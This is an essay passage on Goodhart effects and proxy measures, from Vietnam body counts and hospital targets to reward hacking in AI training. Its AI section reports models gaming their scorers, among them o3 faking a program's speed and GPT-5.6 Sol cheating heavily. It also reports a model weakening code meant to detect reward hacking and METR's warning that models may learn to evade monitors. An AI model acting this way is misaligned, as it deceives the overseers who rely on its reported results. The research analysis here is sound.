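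People might also own the AI companies and live on the dividends, in which case their wishes would still guide a lot of spending, though very unequally. But owners keep their shares only as long as a government protects their property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on their citizens too. Oil-producing countries are a rough precedent. Several governments funded by oil have ruled without much consent, but Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its government also still needed Norwegians as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

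## Measuring what is easy to measure

A bakery that can't cover its costs will close, but an army or a school can carry on for years without anyone knowing how well it is doing. The people in charge still have to compare units, methods and managers. If nobody has chosen an end, or can state it precisely enough to check, they often use whatever they can count. The figure may begin as a proxy for an end that is hard to measure. Once budgets and promotions depend on it, people may start to treat it as the end itself.

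Somebody chose the one number an officer has to raise, perhaps only because it was available. Once that number is set, the officer may seem to have no choice of method, as Ellul thought.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described this drift in a 1971 article for the magazine *Sales Management*, which Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* quotes. He named it after Robert McNamara, an executive at Ford who ran the US Defense Department from 1961 to 1968. It has four steps:

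1. People measure whatever is easy to measure.
2. They disregard the rest.
3. They presume that the rest isn't important.
4. They say that it doesn't exist.

Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* gives a longer version from 1972, in which people at the second step may instead give what is hard to measure "an arbitrary quantitative value". Yankelovich accepted the first step as far as it goes, but called the last step suicide.

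The serious mistake is to treat what hasn't been measured as if it didn't matter. A hospital that publishes its cost per bed, and adds that it hasn't measured how frightened its patients are, has at least told readers what is missing. If it then ranks its wards by cost alone, it gives fear a weight of zero. Giving fear an arbitrary weight may be a lesser fault, because that weight appears in the calculation and readers can object to it.

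People usually connect the fallacy with the Vietnam War, but according to a reader's comment on Sketchplanations, Yankelovich's article drew on his work with Ford while McNamara was there.

### Counting bodies

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could judge their progress by the ground they took. Daddis (2009) explains in *No Sure Victory* that their successors in South Vietnam had no front line. The insurgents could leave an area when American troops arrived and return after the troops left.

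In February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, a list of goals for the year. He was to increase the population living in secure areas by 10 per cent, open 20 per cent more of the main roads and railways, and destroy 30 per cent more enemy bases. He was also to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. The list didn't show how much each goal mattered relative to the others. Westmoreland put enemy losses first because he thought nobody could protect the villages until his troops had beaten the enemy's large units. The army had to count bodies to find out whether enemy losses had overtaken replacements.

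The body count was therefore a reasonable way to measure one of the goals. But officers also used it to judge one another. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible" body, 100 for a captured heavy weapon and 200 for a radio, and lost 500 for each American killed. The total counted toward the platoon's "index of efficiency". Under this scoring, 50 possible bodies offset one American death, and a platoon earned no points for making a village safer.

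Commanders had good reason to exaggerate. After a siege in 1965, Major Charles Beckwith refused to give a figure until his men could go outside the wire and count. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, headquarters in Saigon had announced five times as many. *The War in Numbers* (2024) quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalling that superiors told him to make up a number. Some units also counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. Defense Department analysts estimated that the number of enemy killed was 29 per cent below the official figure for 1966 and 34 per cent below it for 1967.

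*The War in Numbers* nevertheless argues that the official totals for enemy losses may have been about right. Many enemy soldiers died of disease, or in bombing where no American could count them, and these deaths may have offset the invented ones. Even accurate totals would not have shown a general which of his battalions was doing well, because errors that cancel out across a country may not cancel out within a battalion.

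In 1967 the Americans added a measure closer to what they wanted. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, officials rated nearly 12,000 hamlets. Those in category A had a working government, with services such as schools and health care, and almost no insurgents. The ratings ran down through E to a final category for hamlets the insurgents controlled completely. By the beginning of 1970 four-fifths of the hamlets were in categories A to C, though less than 4 per cent were in A.

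Officers whose careers depended on the ratings could push them up, and some hamlets under insurgent control were missing from the government's lists. The rating system was already highly controversial at the time, as Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency*. But *The War in Numbers* considers it probably more realistic than the body count. The ratings also recorded something real, since *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used them and found that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled the area.

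### What officials knew

Many officials knew the figures were misleading. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it didn't happen again, but by December he was admitting that the war was going badly. In March 1966 a study for the army's chief of staff concluded that the war "must be fought" and won in the villages. Westmoreland recommended downgrading the study to a "conceptual document". Victor Krulak, a Marine general, warned McNamara that killing insurgents could do more harm than good if it devastated friendly areas.

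In 1967 intelligence officers realised that they had been undercounting guerrillas and militia. The evidence pointed to an enemy strength of well over 400,000, but officers had already given the press a figure of 297,000, and they chose their figures to suit it. Westmoreland's headquarters dropped the militias and political workers from the total, and in October reported about 236,000. It put the number of North Vietnamese regular troops in the South at 55,744 at the end of January 1968, as the enemy's Tet Offensive began. By July it had raised this estimate to 93,501.

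Yankelovich's four steps fit the platoon contest better than they fit headquarters, which measured much more than bodies. War on the Rocks counts more than 180 measures there and argues that the body count did most of its harm in the field. Daddis concludes that by measuring everything, the command in a real sense measured nothing, because its staff rarely connected the figures with their aims. Crane (2012), reviewing the published version of *No Sure Victory*, agrees that the system "mistook effort for progress".

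In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith (1971) defended McNamara's Systems Analysis office, where they had worked. The office mainly compared weapons and forces by their costs and likely results. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, described such work as rigorous thinking, preferably quantitative, about what a course of action would gain and use up. If an admiral wanted more missiles, an analyst could ask how many more targets each extra missile would destroy. Enthoven and Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little such analysis, and Time's reviewer thought they made a strong case (*Too Little McNamara?*).

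The record partly supports them. Their office estimated how far the body count was inflated and pointed out that padded claims "kept everyone happy". Other figures gave reason to doubt Westmoreland's strategy. According to one army report, the enemy had started 88 per cent of the fighting. An enemy who can choose when to fight can also limit his losses, so those losses might never exceed his replacements. But this defends the analysts better than McNamara. When he visited a division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its body count was lower than another unit's.

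### Goodhart and Campbell

In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. In response, the patrols went where there were the most boats instead of where they were most likely to find smuggled weapons. Before the advisers started using this measure, a large number of searches may well have been a sign of a good crew.

This is a Goodhart effect, in which a proxy tracks its end less closely once people optimise the proxy. It also occurs in AI systems that developers train on a proxy. The effect is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he made what he called a throwaway remark about monetary targets at a conference in Australia in 1975. He said that observed statistical regularities "tend to collapse" once people put pressure on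 them for control purposes.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been genuine, rather than a coincidence, under the institutions that existed when the data were collected. For example, bank deposits may be a good guide to total lending until the central bank penalises banks whose deposits grow too fast. The banks then have a reason to arrange loans in forms that don't create deposits.

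In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Police could raise it by not recording some complaints, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including ones he might not have committed. The false records make the statistic inaccurate, and the bargain also damages justice, because a burglar who admits to more crimes spends less time in prison.

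### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a reward can do this kind of damage even if nobody cheats. In a simple version of their model, a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week drilling pupils for a test and *t*₂ hours encouraging their curiosity. She finds the two equally tiring, and likes her job enough to work 30 hours for a flat salary. The school can measure only the results of the drilling, for which it pays a bonus of *b* dollars an hour. She chooses her hours to make this as large as possible:

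*b t*₁ − ½(*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 30)²

The second term is the dollar cost to her of working more or less than she would like. If she moves an hour from curiosity to drilling, her total hours stay the same and she earns another *b* dollars. So with any bonus, however small, she moves all her curiosity hours to drilling. She then adds drilling hours until another hour would cost her as much as the bonus, at 30 + *b* hours. With a bonus of $5, she drills for 35 hours and spends none on curiosity.

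Without a bonus, the teacher works 30 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so the school can ask for 15 hours on each task. Suppose that pupils need both, and that the value of their education is *t*₁ × *t*₂. That value is 225 with the flat salary and zero with the bonus, even though the teacher works five hours longer with the bonus, so the school does best to offer none.

Most teachers would not give up on curiosity so readily. Suppose that each hour of drilling a bonus adds takes away only *k* hours of the other work, and that an hour is worth *v*₁ dollars to the school if she spends it on drilling and *v*₂ if she spends it on curiosity. An extra hour of drilling then brings a net gain of *v*₁ − *k v*₂. She will go on adding hours until the next one would cost her more than the bonus, so the school should set the bonus equal to the net gain:

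*b* = *v*₁ − *k v*₂

If both kinds of work are worth $20 an hour and *k* is 0.8, the best bonus is $4. A school that left curiosity out because it couldn't measure it would pay $20. (If test results also depend on luck and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is lower still.)

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work so that some people do the measurable tasks for a bonus and others do the rest for a salary. This distinction may help with a disagreement, described in strategy+business, between the American professors Robert Kaplan and Johnson. Kaplan considers numerical targets essential to a profitable company, while Johnson considers managing by them fundamentally dangerous. Kaplan could be right about data-entry clerks and Johnson about teachers.

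### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2004 the British government required English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and managers who failed could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was ready to start timing their wait. Hospitals recorded that 96 per cent of patients left the emergency department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

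The target still seems to have saved lives. In a 2018 study of hospital records, the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that departures bunched just before the deadline. Every English hospital had the same target, so they had no hospitals without it for comparison. Instead, they estimated what would have happened without the target by extending the smooth parts of the curve of waiting times on either side of the bunching. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average and cut their death rate by 14 per cent. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people, perhaps partly to meet the deadline. These estimates assume that the curve would have been smooth without the target.

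In the teacher's formula, *k* was positive because drilling took time from something else that mattered, but in these hospitals it may have been negative. If treating people sooner also improves their care, a reward for speed improves something the target doesn't measure.

### Why people want numbers

The historian Theodore Porter defended measurement on political grounds in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials often adopt strict numerical rules because outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, made its cost-benefit rules more rigorous when railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its projects. French state engineers had more prestige and could rely more on their own judgment. A rule that a dam must return more than it costs makes it harder for an official to build a bad one in a friend's district.

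Porter also saw the drawback and called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A farmer can check the engineers' arithmetic more easily than he can find out why they counted the electricity but not his flooded fields.

Campbell also supported measurement. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he urged governments to test their reforms, and complained that a government committed to a reform in advance can't bear to learn that it has failed. Without figures, such a government can go on calling the reform a success.

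Simple formulas also often predict better than experts. In 2000 William Grove and his colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert was clearly better in at most about one in six. Experts can be tired or swayed by an irrelevant detail, while a formula always gives the same result from the same facts.

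These studies dealt with settled questions, such as whether a patient would relapse, and the people concerned usually had no reason to change the facts that went into the formula. Suppose a clinic finds that patients who miss appointments tend to relapse, and starts discharging anyone who attends ten in a row. Patients who want to leave will then attend whether or not they are getting better, and the formula may lose its advantage over a doctor who talks to them.

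### A bad measure or no settled end

A hospital that records false waiting times has a different problem from an army that can't agree on what it is trying to achieve, though both may blame their figures. The hospital has a settled end but measures it badly. Everyone agrees that patients should not wait for hours, so a patient survey can expose the false records, and an inspector could correct them by timing the waits.

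General Julian Ewell defended the body count, while Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, thought the army should measure whether the population was secure. Correcting the army's false counts would not have shown which of them was right. They disagreed partly about facts, since killing enemy soldiers might or might not have made villages safer. But Daddis finds that the army never agreed on its strategy or on where the main threat lay, and that Abrams never revised the measures he had inherited.

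One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask people what evidence would persuade them to give up the figure. A hospital's managers and patients need a better measure if both would accept the inspector's times over the official ones. But if two generals would still want different figures after agreeing on what each one showed, they need to decide on their aim.

The multitask model applies only after such a decision. A school can't calculate the right bonus for drilling until it has some idea of what curiosity is worth.

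## Proxy measures and Goodhart effects in AI systems

Developers train AI systems much as the school paid its teacher, by rewarding what they can measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually a proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build the score from people's judgments, another AI system's labels, or automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

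For open-ended tasks like answering questions, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score millions of answers nobody has read. If people slightly preferred long or flattering answers, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher, and training on its scores will make them more common.

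Training gives no weight to qualities that the score omits. Suppose programs are scored only on whether they pass a set of tests. Two programs that pass get the same score even if only one is easy to read, so training favours neither. Training will even reinforce a habit that makes programs harder to read if it helps one more program in a thousand pass.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, because neither can specify everything they want. A builder who agrees to fit a kitchen as cheaply as possible knows not to leave the gas pipe leaking, even if the contract doesn't mention gas. Training an AI system on cost alone would favour leaving the leak if a proper joint cost a dollar more.

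### Ten places on a news page

Suppose an AI system fills ten places on a news page with *x* celebrity stories and *y* local ones, where *x* + *y* = 10. The page is worth √*x* + √*y* to its readers, so each extra story of one kind adds less than the one before. The system's score counts only *x*, because celebrity stories get the clicks.

| Celebrity stories (*x*) | Local stories (*y*) | Proxy | True value |
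|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A developer who tried values of *x* from 2 to 5 would find that the page improved whenever the score rose, and might reasonably trust the score. The page gets worse beyond 5, and beyond 8 it is worse than when the system started. Replacing the last local story adds 0.16 to the value of the celebrity stories but subtracts 1 from the value of the local stories.

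*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model in which a designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the objective covers.

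"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The system's value to the designer is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system is optimized for a score that counts only the first two. As the score increases, the value rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14, when the two counted attributes reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

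In both examples the loss is limited because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, as a household's savings can fall far below zero. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) mentions a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must invest too little in the qualities those measures leave out.

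### Ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide Goodhart effects into four types. A basketball club that recruits by height could run into all of them:

- Regressional: height is only part of ability, so the tallest recruits will usually play less well than their height suggests. (*Embedded Agency* (2019) also uses basketball to illustrate this type.)
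- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme heights. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the club raises its players' measured height without improving their play, for instance by giving them thicker soles.
- Adversarial: candidates who want a place on the team put lifts in their own shoes.

The news page is an extremal case because its score was a good guide in the range where a developer first looked but a bad one outside it.

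In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy (a rule for how to act) above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The robot can never raise a score that counts only the attic and the bedroom by doing a worse job. But if the score counts only the attic, cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

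This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose its score counts the attic and the bedroom. Under one plan, it cleans the attic on 60 per cent of days and does nothing else. Under another, it cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on half of them. The first plan has a higher average score (0.6 against 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same value.

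Requiring a proxy to be unhackable is a very strict standard, as the paper acknowledges. A dishwashing robot's score is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though the robot is unlikely to come across that policy in training. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a narrower definition, in which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces something worse than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. If the news page with *x* = 2 is the base, stopping at *x* = 7 isn't reward hacking, because the page is then worth 4.38, which is no worse than the base. Stopping at *x* = 9 is reward hacking, because the page is then worth only 4, which is worse than the base. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the score is hackable wherever optimisation stops.

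### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them against the gold score.

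One method of optimising is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by a distance *d*, the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence. For this method

*d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so *d* is about 2.4 when *n* is 1,000 and about 3.2 when *n* is 60,000. The gold score followed the formula

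*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* reflects the initial benefit of optimising and *β* the damage from overdoing it. By this formula the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted what happened up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

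Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment can't show how soon real users would notice a decline.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline with these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix it.

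### When optimising a bad proxy still helps

Gao and colleagues point out that random error alone need not make results worse. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 2 points above average on the goal, and one that scores 6 points above will be 3 points above. Since their gold scores fell, something besides independent noise must also have been involved.

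A proxy may fail because very large errors are too common. Heights are light-tailed, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, whereas wealth is heavy-tailed, and a few people have many thousands of times the average. If a proxy's errors are light-tailed, the option with the highest score is probably good but overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal isn't, that option is probably an ordinary one with an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a bell curve, but finds that the goal can fall as the proxy rises if the errors have a thick enough tail.

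*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves something similar for language models penalised for moving too far from the original model. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original. The reward models the paper measured seemed to be light-tailed, though it warns that future sources of reward may not be.

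Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect benign when the proxy stops being correlated with the goal but the goal keeps rising anyway. They prove that this happens with bell curves as long as the goal varies more than the error. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the average value of the goal is roughly

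*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, the goal rises two-thirds as fast as the threshold. But if *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, so that the error varies more than the goal and tends to be large for bad options, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point added to the threshold.

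On the news page, once *x* passes 5, the system raises its score by giving up things readers value, so the error grows as the page gets worse. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues' curves fell even if reward models have light-tailed errors.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Some models raise their scores by getting round a test instead of doing the task it was meant to check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, describes many examples and concentrates on OpenAI's model o3. One task asked for a program that ran as fast as possible. o3 wrote one that looked up the correct answer instead of calculating it and stopped the scorer from timing it properly, so the program was measured as almost infinitely fast.

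METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where o3 eventually did it in every run of one task. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, which may have made cheating easier, and those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher, because when METR tested its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other found.

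o3 doesn't seem to have misunderstood what users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of these plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR expected the model to recognise the situation as contrived. METR also paid people for good scores on its tasks, and knew of only one case in which a person had cheated in this way. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

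Learning to cheat may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks they knew it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code 12 per cent of the time.

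The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary training would have the same effect. In another version of the experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same actions earned reward in both versions, but in the second they no longer went against the instructions.

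### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected cheating in a higher share of this model's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested in the same way.

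| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those runs out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 | Not given |

The middle estimate is very uncertain because excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities.

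Each way of counting cheating suits a different question. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, because it doesn't produce working software. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly has a reason to leave out the runs where it cheated, since they don't show that it would have failed otherwise. Someone worried about models getting round restrictions might want to know how often the cheating worked. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it published all three figures, so readers can see how much that choice matters.

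More testing would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't tell METR which question its readers are asking. METR also thinks that the amount of cheating depends partly on how it words the tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said that this had not changed its conclusions.)

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems, runs automatic tests on each proposed solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore solve every problem and still fail about a sixth of the benchmark.

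OpenAI had selected problems that were difficult for models, so the error rate among the other 362 is probably lower. It also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Errors in the problems make scores too low, while training on the problems makes them too high, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out for any particular model.

### What developers can do

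Adding the missing item to the score may not be enough to fix it. If the news page's score is *x* + *y*, it equals 10 for every possible page, so the system has no basis for choosing between pages. If it is 2*x* + *y*, the system still fills the page with celebrity stories, and if it is *x* + 2*y*, with local news. Any fixed weighting of the two kinds of story has this problem, because readers' wish for more of one kind depends on how much of it they already have. Scoring the page by the smaller of *x* and *y* would lead the system to five of each, without anyone having worked out the square roots.

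Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, which might reduce their errors. People can also correct a proxy after seeing what it leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback this way and proves, under its assumptions, that optimising the corrected score does no worse than a reference policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people regularly change the objective to reward whatever would currently benefit them most. On the news page, people would reward celebrity stories until *x* reached 5 and then stop or switch. This works if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react, reduces what the objective omits only in exchange for more of what it counts, and doesn't prevent anyone from changing its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the system to affect anything its objective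 omits. That would prevent the harm but keep *y* at 8 and *x* at 2, so readers would never get the better page.

Another response is to keep the proxy and stop early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from the original had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner. A developer still has to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the number of comparisons *M* behind the reward model. In their analysis, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

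√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, moving further brings little benefit and risks making the answers worse. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, although another AI model again took the place of people.

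Stopping optimisation early may matter more as systems become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true objective. A much simpler proxy can still lead to an improvement if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

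Developers could also make a system uncertain about its objective, so that it treats the score as evidence of what people want. Suppose the news system gives equal probability to two possibilities, that the page's value is √*x* and that it is √*x* + √*y*. It then maximises expected value by stopping at *x* = 8, where readers are no worse off than at the start. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask them what they like. If it gives the second possibility a probability of only 20 per cent, it goes on to about *x* = 9.6, and the page is worth 3.72. Uncertainty about other things won't help if the system never considers that local news might matter, so somebody still has to include the right end among the possibilities.

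People can also review the results. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier to look for signs of reward hacking in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR then read the 15 cases with the highest scores, along with some others, and confirmed that the classifier had identified real examples.

But reviewers can miss things, and their approval becomes another proxy if developers train on it. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR thinks using the monitor to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring program would be better, though harder. For the same reason, METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved.

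### Who has lost anything?

By definition, a Goodhart effect requires an end as well as a proxy. The failure of one score after another therefore doesn't show that there was never an end behind them, since without an end none of the scores could have failed. Gao and colleagues knew that their optimised answers were getting worse only because they had a gold score to compare them with. The news page gets worse after *x* = 5 only because its readers want some local news. A publisher who wants only clicks has no reason to object when *x* reaches 10.

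People can notice that a proxy has missed their end without having a formula for that end. Readers, for example, can see that ten celebrity stories make a poor news page. In METR's task, the scoring program failed to capture the user's intention, but that intention was clear enough that o3 answered no all ten times it was asked whether its approach followed it. A Goodhart effect therefore shows the harm a poor specification can do, but it doesn't show that there was no end to specify. It also leaves open whose end should count, since the publisher and the readers can look at the same page and disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.
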